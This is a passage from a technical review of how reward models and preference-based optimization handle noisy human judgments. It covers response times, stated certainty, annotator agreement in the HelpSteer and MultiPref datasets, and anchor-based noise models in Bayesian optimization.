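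This would correct the ranking of X and Y from the earlier example, where X beat the reference response 88% of the time and Y, the better response, only 68%. The relevant percentiles are the 13.5th for X and the 47th for Y. If the response time in seconds is six divided by the momentary gap, the times at those percentiles are 3 seconds for X and 2 seconds for Y. The shorter time correctly indicates that Y has the larger gap. Averaging all response times would not isolate the gap.

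Differences in reading time or caution between the two comparisons would undermine this result too. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show how to predict exact choice shares for new pairs, but that result assumes the same noise distribution for every pair.

### Learning from choices and times together

Response times add the most information when the preference is strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reached this conclusion for systems that choose which questions to ask, and the drift-diffusion model shows why. With the barrier and $\sigma$ both set to 1, a choice with a drift of 0.5 gives 0.79 units of Fisher information about the drift, and adding the response time raises this to 0.92. With a drift of 2, the choice alone gives only 0.07 units because nearly everyone picks the same option, and adding the response time raises this almost sevenfold,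 to 0.48.

Since reward-model data rarely repeat a pair, a developer has to predict the mean time from the options. Simply dividing by this prediction passes any error on to the reward. Sawarni and colleagues therefore start with rough estimates of the gap, $\tilde r$, and the mean time, $\tilde t$, and then minimize the average of

$$\big(Y - (T-\tilde t)\,\tilde r - r\,\tilde t\,\big)^2,$$

where $Y$ is the coded choice, $T$ is the recorded time and $r$ is the new estimate of the gap. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the true mean time is 0.482, but the rough estimates are 1.8 and 0.53. Simple division gives a gap of 1.82, while this loss gives 1.98. The middle term reduces the error because it makes the remaining error proportional to the product of the errors in the two rough estimates.

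Sawarni and colleagues tested the loss on simulated choices and times. With 2,000 comparisons and a barrier of 0.5, the mean squared error of the estimated rewards was 13.1 for choices alone and 9.3 with times. With a barrier of 2.5, the errors were 20.2 and 10.1. Higher barriers hurt the choice-only method because cautious people almost always pick the better option, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. At picking the better option, the new loss did about as well as the simpler method of dividing by the predicted time. At the highest barrier, the utility lost through wrong picks was 0.309 with the new loss, 0.317 with the simpler method and 0.376 with choices alone.

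Another test used images and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of people's preferences between generated images. The new loss again did best, but the test included no human response times. An existing reward model and the drift-diffusion formula generated the choices and times.

Sawarni and colleagues also state that a small error in the assumed reading time has only a second-order effect. That seems too optimistic. The loss protects against errors in the predicted mean time, but a wrong reading time also shifts the recorded times. If every decision time is 0.1 units too long, the estimate for a drift of 2 falls to 0.964/0.582, or 1.66. If the excess is 0.05 units, the estimate falls to 1.81. Halving the timing error therefore only roughly halves the error in the estimate, whereas a second-order effect would shrink to a quarter.

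Response times might also help models that adapt to a new person from a few examples, without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone cannot make this work for every possible person, and that response times that follow a drift-diffusion model can supply the missing information.

### Tests on real response times

Echenique and colleagues use a simpler loss. For a coded choice $z$, a time $t$ and a predicted ratio $g$, it is

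$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,t\,g^2 - z\,g.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $tg = z$, so over many comparisons $g$ settles at the mean choice divided by the mean time. The method still works if people start with a random lean toward one option, as long as the lean averages to zero, even though the likelihood of the data is then very hard to compute.

In one experiment, 100 people chose between a smaller amount of money now and $10 later. Models fitted to each person's first 100 choices were used to predict the remaining 40 or so. The model that used both choices and response times was wrong on 6.3% of predictions, compared with 7.5% for the model that used choices alone, a difference of about one choice for every two people. A competing "race" model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first option with enough evidence is chosen, was wrong on 12.2%. Almost 90% of people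 seemed more willing to wait when the model included response times than when it used choices alone.

This is good evidence that real response times contain useful information, but not that they can measure unequal noise, because each person's model had only one barrier and one noise level. The drift-diffusion model also seems to have been only approximately right, since people's times varied less than it predicted. About 95% of observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, whereas the model implies that only about 80% should.

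People may also differ in their preferences. Suppose 70% of people have a gap of 0.5 in favor of A, 30% have a gap of 2 in favor of B, and everyone has a barrier of 1 and a $\sigma$ of 1. A wins 52% of the time, although the average gap is 0.25 in favor of B. Dividing the overall mean choice by the overall mean time still favors A, with a gap of 0.04.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem for people who share a barrier, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. They first estimate the barrier from the extremely fast answers, whose frequency depends mainly on it. They then multiply each coded choice by a weight that depends on the response time. With a barrier of 1, the weight is 3 for an answer after 0.25 units of time, about 1 after 0.5 units and about 0.16 after 1 unit. They prove that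 the average of these weighted choices equals the average gap, whatever the mix of preferences.

In simulations, the error of this method kept falling as the data grew, while the error of Bradley-Terry leveled off. Another test used 13,793 choices by 98 people from the same money experiment to recover the relative weights that people on average gave to money and delay. With samples of 5,000 anonymous choices, the cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone. The estimates were therefore off in direction by about 4 and 6.5 degrees, respectively.

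The target was the average of Bradley-Terry estimates fitted to each person's choices. Each estimate is in units of that person's own noise, so people with less noisy choices had more influence on the average. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators. The method gives fast answers large weights, which makes it vulnerable to people who click without reading.

### Trusting only the order of the times

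Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid most of these assumptions by using only the order of the times, and only among comparisons that should be similar. For example, they may group comparisons by annotator and text length. Within each group, the model learns to assign larger utility gaps to faster answers. For two comparisons with gaps $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ in favor of the chosen options, where the first answer was faster, training maximizes

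$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}.$$

The first factor increases when the model assigns a larger gap to the comparison answered faster. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, which is the only factor left when a group contains only one comparison.

In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues gave five groups of comparisons different typical speeds, as if they came from different annotators. In one version, the gap determined the choice probability and the average time separately. In the other, the drift-diffusion model produced both. The table shows how often each method predicted choices correctly after training on 50 comparisons:

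| Method | Separate choices and times | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no times | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank without groups | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Predicting the times from the gaps | 64.8% | 71.4% |

Using response times without groups did more harm than good. With groups, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's performance using only 61% to 83% as much data. That range includes the results for a third version without random errors.

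Real annotation times were much less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared responses from language models, with four annotations per pair. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, the standard Bradley-Terry model scored 52.6%. ResponseRank scored 47.2% with real response times and 47.7% with random rankings, so the response times did not improve on random rankings.

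The recorded times were barely correlated with how much annotators agreed (−0.05 overall and −0.08 within annotators). Within annotators, they were more strongly correlated with text length (0.47). The recorded times also included rating the strength of the preference and explaining the choice, so these results don't rule out that the time of the choice alone would be informative. In the money experiment, by contrast, people only had to compare two amounts and a delay.

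Agreement itself worked much better as a ranking signal. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how strongly the four annotators agreed, the score rose to 55.6%. Using agreement as a soft label in the Bradley-Terry loss improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.314), and using the annotators' average preference as the label lowered it by 0.4 points (p = 0.694). A soft label requires a particular reward gap for each level of agreement, while a ranking requires only that pairs with more agreement have larger gaps.

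ResponseRank treats both speed and agreement as signs of a stronger preference, so it does not estimate a noise scale. If two pairs in the same group have equal gaps but one has noisier evidence, the drift-diffusion model predicts faster answers for the noisy pair. ResponseRank would then push the noisy pair's gap above the other pair's. Grouping by annotator and text length removes some differences in speed, but not those caused by noise within a group.

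## Survey and annotation records: do stated certainty and strength predict reliability?

Economists who estimate the value of things without a market price, such as a quiet street or a clean lake, often ask people to choose between hypothetical options. Many also ask how certain people are of each choice, and some have let the noise scale depend on the answer. AI developers collect a similar signal when they ask annotators how much better one response is than another. Both kinds of record can show whether these extra answers predict reliability, provided that nobody has already removed the unreliable choices.

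### Certainty in choice surveys

Dave, Toner and Chen (2023), in *Accounting for respondent's preference uncertainty in choice experiments*, interviewed people in a Lisbon neighborhood surrounded by busy roads. One question offered a choice between two noisy apartments with good views. One had very good sunlight for a service charge of €70 a month, and the other had good sunlight for €50. A random utility model uses many such choices to estimate a weight for each feature. Dividing the weight on sunlight by the weight on money gives how much people would pay for more sunlight.

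Some people chose an apartment and then said whether they were "absolutely certain" or "not so certain". Others used a single scale that ran from "definitely A" through "uncertain" to "definitely B". The single scale is harder to interpret because someone may pick "definitely A" when they think A is much better or when they are sure it is slightly better.

Economists have handled unsure answers in several ways. In surveys that ask whether people would pay a certain price, they often recode an unsure yes as a no, which treats doubt as a preference. They can also give unsure answers less weight, or keep every answer as it is and give the unsure ones a larger noise scale, as a confidence-based model does.

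Lundhede, Olsen and colleagues (2009), in *Handling respondent uncertainty in choice experiments*, compared recoding uncertain answers with giving them a larger noise scale, using two environmental surveys. Some of the three recoding methods seemed to reduce the noise, but recoding generally had no significant effect on willingness to pay and tended to make the estimates less precise. When they let the noise scale depend on stated certainty, the noise fell as certainty rose. Modelling the scale this way did not improve the model's performance much, but they still found it much more appealing than recoding.

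Noise can differ greatly between choices even when modeling the difference improves fit only slightly. Suppose every choice has a utility gap of 1, and the noise scale is 0.5 for half of the choices and 2 for the other half. People then choose the better option 88% of the time in the first half and 62% in the second. A model with a single noise scale predicts 75% throughout, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the choices people actually made is 57%. For a model with the correct noise scale for each half, that mean is 60%, only three percentage points higher despite the fourfold difference in noise.

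The same choices would arise if the noise scale were always 1 and the gap were 2 for half of the people and 0.5 for the rest. Lundhede and colleagues' models let preferences vary between people, which reduces the risk of mistaking stronger preferences for less noise, but they estimate that variation from a limited number of choices per person.

As in the snack experiments, choices that people say they are certain about may also look less noisy partly because of luck in their momentary impressions. Lundhede and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting another model, which predicts the noise from characteristics of the person and the question that tend to affect certainty. These are fixed before the person answers, so they cannot reflect how a particular choice happened to turn out.

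Accounting for uncertainty can still matter for policy. *Decision uncertainty in multi-attribute stated preference studies* (Dekker, Hess and colleagues, 2015) treated uncertainty as a hidden variable in a survey about flood protection. Estimated willingness to pay for lower flood risk rose once the model accounted for how people responded to their own uncertainty.

### What else raises certainty

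*Tough and easy choices* (2011) found in two surveys about nature that people were significantly more certain when they preferred their chosen option to the next best one by a wider margin. In *Choice certainty and deliberative thinking in discrete choice experiments*, Regier, Sicsic and Watson (2019) report that every study they reviewed on this question found the same, and that every study that tested whether more certain choices are less noisy found that they are. Surveys therefore support reading certainty as a sign of both the gap between options and the noise in the choice, and an analyst who treats it purely as a measure of noise will count small gaps twice.

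Some influences on stated certainty have little to do with either the gap or the noise. *Tough and easy choices* also found that certainty rose with income, and found some evidence that men were more certain than women. If richer people express more certainty without choosing more consistently, a confidence-based noise scale will give their preferences too much weight.

The wording of the question can change what a certainty rating measures. Hensher, Rose and Beck (2012), in *Are there specific design elements of choice experiments and types of people*, asked people in Sydney to choose between petrol, diesel and hybrid cars, then to rate from 1 to 10 how sure they were that they would really make that choice. These ratings depended on how many of the cars a person found acceptable and how the cars compared with a familiar one. Someone may be quite sure which of three cars is best and still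 doubt that they would buy it.

That doubt can help predict purchases, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. *Using respondent uncertainty to mitigate hypothetical bias in a stated choice experiment* found that willingness to pay was three times as high in hypothetical choices as in choices that required payment, and that the bias was related to stated certainty. Recoding choices with certainty below 7 out of 10 brought the two figures close together. But Regier and colleagues also describe a study with a threshold of 9 in which recoding made the bias worse and reweighting had no effect. A general tendency to overstate willingness to pay shifts the utility gap in one direction, so increasing the noise scale is the wrong way to correct it.

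Another problem is that people who are always certain may not be thinking hard. Regier and colleagues argue that careful people should feel sure about easy questions and unsure about hard ones, so their certainty should vary. They tested this in a survey of 812 women in France about breast cancer screening and one of 1,200 Canadians about genetic test results. People whose certainty was high on average but varied between questions took longer, relied less on shortcuts and chose more consistently. They were also more likely to choose the clearly better option when tested on this.

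A confidence-based model would give heavy weight to the answers of a careless person who always reports full certainty. Suppose this person receives a noise scale of 0.5, while a careful person who reports moderate certainty receives 1. If two options are equally good under the model, the careless person's answer counts as having four times as much Fisher information. Measuring certainty relative to each person's own average would remove this advantage, but also hide any real differences in reliability between people.

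Uggeldahl, Jacobsen and colleagues (2016), in *Choice certainty in Discrete Choice Experiments*, used eye tracking to look for a sign of certainty that doesn't rely on what people say. They counted how often people's gaze moved between the options. People who looked back and forth more often reported less certainty and made noisier choices. But the relationship between gaze shifts and noise was no longer significant once the model included response time, which also predicted stated certainty better. Looking back and forth takes time, so the two measures probably overlap a good deal.

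### Confidence in text annotation

In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) asked annotators whether sentences expressed an emotion and how confident they were. Annotators disagreed more when they were less confident. But they were also more confident when a sentence seemed to express a stronger emotion, much as people are more confident about larger utility gaps.

Confidence seems less useful for finding the most reliable annotators. *MentalManip* (2024), a dataset of conversations labeled for psychological manipulation, compared the average confidence of 17 annotators with how often each agreed with the others. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.21, p = 0.41). With only 17 people, a correlation would have to be about ±0.5 to be significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Some annotators also required stronger evidence than others before they called something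 manipulation, so an annotator could be consistent and still disagree with the rest.

### Agreement in the HelpSteer3 data

Annotators comparing AI responses usually rate how strongly they prefer one, not how confident they are. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, they chose the response they preferred and one of three levels of preference. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid.

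Khorasani and colleagues tested whether stronger votes predict what another annotator will say. For each pair of responses, they set one vote aside and kept the case only if all the other annotators preferred the same response. They then averaged the strength of those other votes, counting "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3, and checked whether the held-out vote agreed on the direction. This gave 7,165 held-out votes:

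| Average strength of the other votes | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

In a separate, larger part of the data, the difference between high and low strength was similar, at 4.2 percentage points. Khorasani and colleagues caution that these figures apply only where the other annotators agreed. NVIDIA had also filtered the votes before releasing them, which is a more serious problem.

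In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 ("response 1 is much better") to 3 ("response 2 is much better"). The developers kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. If five people voted 3, 3, 2, −1 and −3, for example, the released data would contain only 3, 3 and 2, and the pair would look unanimous although two of the five people preferred the other response.

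This filter guarantees the two figures of 100%. Suppose two of the remaining votes favor response 2 and one favors response 1. The dissenting vote is −1 or lower, and no other vote can be more than 2 points away from it, so the other two must both be 1. The votes can therefore disagree on the better response only if all three annotators chose "slightly better". If the other two votes average more than 1, the held-out vote must agree with them.

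The published counts fit this explanation. The 7,165 votes come from 2,467 pairs. A unanimous pair contributes three held-out votes, while a split pair contributes only the dissenting one, because holding out either of the others leaves two people who disagree. The totals therefore imply 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones. The low-strength row contains 118 dissenting votes, which is all of them.

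Even random answers would produce this pattern. If three annotators each picked one of the six grades at random, there would be 216 equally likely combinations of votes, and 60 would pass the filter. In 54 of those 60, all three votes would point the same way. On the same test, agreement would be 90% at low strength and 100% at middle and high strength. Agreement at low strength is higher in the real data than in this random case, but the perfect scores at higher strength are not evidence that strength predicts reliability.

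The filter raised overall agreement considerably in HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's earlier dataset. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes and 0.843 after the filter, which removed outlying votes and 10% of the pairs. It reached 0.878 after the developers also dropped pairs whose average vote rounded to zero. They describe these pairs as low-confidence, but some may have been near-ties that people could judge quite precisely, and those help show how large the gap between responses is.

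### What the strength grades measure

HelpSteer2 also lets us check whether strength reflects the utility gap, because annotators scored the helpfulness of each response before comparing the two. The final preference score correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Among the strongest preferences, 93% had a helpfulness difference of 3 or 4 points out of a possible 4. This suggests that strength largely measures the gap, though the correlation may be inflated because the same people gave both ratings in one sitting and the developers filtered and averaged them.

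Weak preferences may also be less reliable. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of this 5.1-point difference came from "slightly better", which favored the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. If the imbalance reflects a tendency to favor the response read last, that tendency mainly affects weak preferences, as one would expect if they are easier to sway. Wang and colleagues also mention that better models may have written more of the second responses, which could explain the imbalance without any bias from the annotators.

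Annotators use the same grades differently. In one example on NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* page, three annotators preferred the same answer to a programming question, but one called it slightly better, one better and one much better. Groups of annotators also differ. One company supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and they most often chose "better". Another supplied those for questions in languages other than English, and their overall scores clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained people to give stronger judgments, or that the questions in other languages were easier, so the responses differed less. If training explains the difference, a fixed margin for each grade would represent a different utility gap in each group.

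### Disagreement before filtering

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analyzed votes that had not been filtered for agreement. They used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and about 12,000 from HelpSteer2, including the pairs that NVIDIA had left out of its release. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each annotator's preference from their helpfulness scores.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
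|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs where annotators disagreed on the better response | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |

The middle row leaves out pairs where every annotator's preference was slight or a tie. The last row shows that the perfect agreement in the filtered data is misleading, because in more than a tenth of all pairs one annotator strongly prefers one response while another strongly prefers the other.

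Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagree and sorted the causes into ten categories, with some pairs having several causes. The most common was length, which played a role in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response took 356 words and the other 53. Unclear requests played a role in about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset. One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other imitated the program's command prompt. Factual mistakes and other errors played a role in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

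Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than simple noise. Their examples make this plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators. Also, no annotator judged the same pair twice. Someone who chose the long answer about the necklace may always prefer detail, or may have had no strong view and could have chosen differently the next day.

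### Two ways to get an even split

Suppose half of all annotators choose response A and half choose B. They might firmly disagree, with half having a utility gap of 3 in favor of A, the other half having a gap of 3 in favor of B, and a noise scale of 1. Or they might have no opinion, and each person makes up an answer effectively at random.

| | Firm disagreement | Made-up answers |
|---|---|---|
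| Share who choose A | 50% | 50% |
| Panels of three that all agree | 25% | 25% |
| People who give the same answer twice | 91% | 50% |

Asking the same people again helps distinguish firm disagreement from made-up answers, but asking more people does not, because randomly chosen panels look the same in both cases. With firm disagreement, each person picks their favorite 95% of the time, so they give the same answer twice with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 91%. If 20 people judged the pair twice, about 18 would repeat their answer, compared with about 10 if the answers were made up.

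Made-up answers can also look stable. Someone without an opinion may always choose the response on the left, and so give the same answer every time they see the same pair in the same order. Swapping the two responses for the second judgment would expose this habit.

A Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a gap of zero. That is right for the pair with made-up answers, but wrong for everyone in the group that firmly disagrees, since each of them strongly prefers one response. Honest confidence ratings would distinguish the two pairs, because only the people who firmly disagree would feel sure.

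However, a confidence-based noise scale would misuse that information. If sure answers get a noise scale of 0.5 and unsure ones get 2, each vote on the controversial pair carries 16 times as much Fisher information as an unsure vote at a gap of zero. The model therefore assigns high confidence to the two responses being equally good. With only one vote per pair, as in most reward-model data, the initial gradient toward the chosen response is four times as large for the controversial pair, even though the next annotator might choose the other response with equal confidence.

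### When people contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for people who judged the same thing more than once. It argues that annotation data mix genuine preferences with at least two other kinds of answer. Some people have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out.

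Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI responses, where a person scored exactly the same exchange on different occasions and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, like the scores for the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, like the scores for the Kanye West answer. Most of the others looked like mistakes in doing the task.

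These proportions cover only contradictory ratings, so they do not measure how common non-attitudes are overall. Ghafouri and colleagues also based the labels partly on the content of the exchanges. They treated a large change in the score as a non-attitude if the exchange gave people no plausible reason to prefer anything.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. In PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. For requests that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Comparisons may be more stable than these ratings, since choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

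They accept that random utility can describe some of this variation. If a person chooses A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, the person has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn it. They object to treating two other kinds of answer the same way: those with no preference behind them, and those that depend on wording or presentation order. An unusually large noise scale could give the first kind almost no weight. It would not correct the second, because a consistent response to wording shifts the apparent utility in a particular direction.

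Unreliable annotators may also differ from reliable ones in their average judgment. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just random error around a shared opinion. But the rating scale may explain part of the difference, since a person who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

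## Simulated tests of design searches guided by comparisons

Surveys and annotation projects usually use questions fixed in advance. In a search for the best design, each comparison depends on earlier answers, so a wrong noise scale can distort both the model's estimates and the choice of later comparisons.

Suppose a chemist wants a molecule with a property that is expensive to measure, but can often tell which of two candidates looks more promising. Preferential Bayesian optimization models the chemist's utility with a Gaussian process, as in the earlier example of tuning a car's suspension. After each answer, a rule called an acquisition function scores every possible design using the model's estimate of the design's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate. The chemist then compares the highest-scoring design with another, often the winner of the previous comparison.

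Two common rules are expected improvement and the upper confidence bound. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a design would beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty $v(x)$ to the best estimate $\mu(x)$, so a design can score well because its estimate is high or because that estimate is uncertain.

BoTorch, an open-source library from Meta that many researchers use for such searches, fixes the noise at 1 in both its probit and its logistic formula. It compensates by fitting the overall spread of the utilities. This accounts for a chemist who is equally erratic about all molecules, but not one who knows some molecules better than others.

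### Less noise near familiar designs

*Heteroscedastic Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Informative Noise Distributions* (Sinaga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chemist who easily compares glucose-related molecules but struggles with alcohols. In the paper's method, the expert first names some designs, called anchors, that they can judge reliably. These don't have to be good designs, and they are unrelated to the quality thresholds called anchors in some reward models.

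The next step measures how close any other design is to the anchors. A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on each anchor and averages the curves:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h^d}\,k\!\left(\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert}{h}\right).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the anchors, $d$ is the number of settings that describe a design, $k$ is the bell curve and $h$ is its width. One way to choose $h$ is to leave out each anchor in turn and check how well the others predict it.

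Finally, the noise variance of a design falls as the density rises:

$$\sigma^2(x) = a\,e^{-\hat p(x)}.$$

Far from every anchor the density is close to zero, so the variance is close to the scaling factor $a$. A comparison uses the probit formula, with the square root of the two designs' summed variances as the noise scale. The table shows what happens when $a$ is 1 and the utility gap is 0.5:

| Densities of the two designs | Noise variances | Noise scale | Better design wins |
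|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 64% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.14 and 1 | 1.07 | 68% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.52 | 83% |

One unfamiliar design is enough to make a comparison almost as noisy as two.

Anchors have an advantage over confidence ratings because the chemist names the anchors before comparing anything, so they cannot reflect how a particular comparison turned out. The noise estimate from anchors also doesn't rise just because two designs are nearly equal in utility, which avoids counting small gaps twice.

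However, the method attaches noise to single designs, so two alcohols that differ in one obvious respect can get the same noise scale as two that differ in every respect. An earlier workshop paper, *Preferential Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization with Informative Noise Priors* (Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski, 2023), acknowledges that designs with several settings in common may be easier to compare, even if they are no closer by ordinary distance.

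The formula also depends on the units of measurement. If designs differ only in length, a density of 2 per meter is 0.02 per centimeter. Switching to centimeters would raise the noise variance from 0.14 to 0.98 and lower the 83% in the table to 64% for the same designs and expert. Changing $a$ cannot undo this, because $a$ multiplies every variance by the same amount. The 2023 version put a scaling factor inside the exponent, which could compensate for a change of units.

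### More settings require more anchors

If the anchors are independent draws from a true density $p$, and the true noise variance is $a\,e^{-p(x)}$, Sinaga and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimated variance is at most

$$a^2\,C\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the density is and $C$ does not depend on the number of anchors. With $\beta = 2$, halving this bound takes about 2.4 times as many anchors for designs with one setting, 4 times as many for designs with four settings, and 11 times as many for designs with ten. The reason is that a given number of anchors covers a space more thinly when it has more dimensions.

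The bound covers only the error in estimating the density, not the possibility that the expert's reliability follows some other formula or that the anchors are a poor sample of what the expert knows. A chemist who has to name 30 familiar molecules may list those that come to mind first, and several may be near-duplicates.

High dimensions are a problem for these searches even with equal noise. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to searching the whole space at once, and finds that local searches can do substantially better on complex, high-dimensional problems.

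### Steering away from designs that are hard to judge

Sinaga and colleagues also change the rule that picks the next design. They use two existing rules that subtract a penalty for noise:

$$\text{expected improvement} - \lambda\,\sigma(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu(x) + \eta\,v(x) - \lambda\,\sigma^2(x).$$

The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ control how much noise and uncertainty count. The expression on the right favors designs where the model's own uncertainty $v(x)$ is high, because answers can reduce that uncertainty, and penalizes designs where the expert's judgment is noisy.

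The danger is that the search may avoid good designs simply because the expert does not know them. Suppose both weights are 1 and the search has to choose between two molecules:

| Molecule | Best estimate | Uncertainty | Noise variance | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ordinary rule picks the unfamiliar molecule and the penalized rule picks the familiar one. More answers would not change this, because the noise variance depends only on the anchors. Even if the model became certain of both estimates, the penalized scores would be 0.86 and 0.5.

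Sinaga and colleagues accept this trade-off, and suggest that a chemist might settle for a slightly worse molecule in return for more confident answers. That makes sense if noise means that the molecule behaves unpredictably, but here the noise is in the chemist's opinion, and being unfamiliar with a good molecule doesn't make the molecule worse.

There is a way to take noise into account without treating it as a defect of the design. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn how a person wants a task done by showing pairs of movements. They choose the question with the largest expected information gain, which is

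$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{preferences})\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The formula gives high scores to questions whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give reliably. A popular older rule, volume removal, scores a question only by how well it splits the remaining possibilities. With this rule, a robot that knows only that its speed should be between 0 and 10 meters per second might ask whether 4.9 is better than 5.1, which hardly anyone could answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

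Their model has a fixed noise scale, so the hard questions the search avoids are near-ties. With a varying noise scale, the same formula would also lead the search to avoid noisy comparisons. Suppose that one of two molecules is better by 0.5 and that the model considers each equally likely to be the better one. An answer provides about 0.35 bits of information if both molecules have a density of 2, and 0.06 bits if both have a density of 0. The search would therefore ask about unfamiliar molecules less often, but would still do so when the answers were expected to be informative enough.

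### What the simulated tests found

Sinaga and colleagues tested their method on three mathematical functions that stood in for an expert's utility. They compared the two penalized rules with ordinary expected improvement and the ordinary upper confidence bound, and repeated each search 30 times.

| Function | Settings | Where the simulated expert was reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1 | Around one of two similarly good peaks |
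| Branin | 2 | Near the best design |
| Hartmann | 4 | Far from the best design |

They measured performance partly by regret, the shortfall from the best possible utility. Simple regret uses a single design, while cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of all the designs that the search asked about. They also calculated risk-averse versions, which replace the utility $u(x)$ with

$$u(x) - \rho\,\sigma^2(x),$$

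usually with $\rho$ set to three times the highest utility. This makes noise very expensive. Lowering the noise variance by a third of a unit counts for as much as the entire utility of the best design.

The penalized rules did better on the risk-averse measures, as expected, since they are designed to avoid noise. The ordinary measures are more informative. On the sine function, all four rules quickly found an equally good design, but the penalized rules had lower cumulative regret. On the other two functions, the penalized rules chose less noisy designs, and their best values were competitive with those of the ordinary rules.

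The placement of the anchors explains the result for cumulative regret. The 30 anchors for the sine function came from a normal distribution centered on one of its peaks, so a rule that stays close to them also stays close to an excellent design. The ordinary rules did not have this information. The Hartmann function is a fairer test because the simulated expert was familiar with the wrong region, and there the penalty at least did no obvious harm to the best value found.

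The simulated expert also had exactly the noise that the method assumes. Sinaga and colleagues chose a density, computed the noise from it with their own formula, and drew the anchors from the same density. In one variation they replaced the normal density with a Student-t density, which has heavier tails, but the noise still followed their formula. The best value found did not get worse, though one of the penalized rules did worse on the risk-averse measure. Their tests do not cover an expert who overestimates their own knowledge or whose noise depends on the pair being compared.

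The advantage on the risk-averse measure remained under two other ways of approximating the Gaussian process. Changing how the method chose the width of the bell curves did not change the ordinary results, but it made one penalized rule perform worse on the risk-averse measures.

The 2023 workshop paper reported only the best value found. With five anchors and three runs per method, the simple anchor model did no better than ordinary expected improvement, and a more elaborate noise model did poorly. Sinaga and colleagues called those results "not conclusive". The later tests are much larger, but they still give little reason to expect a better final design.

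### "No difference" as an answer

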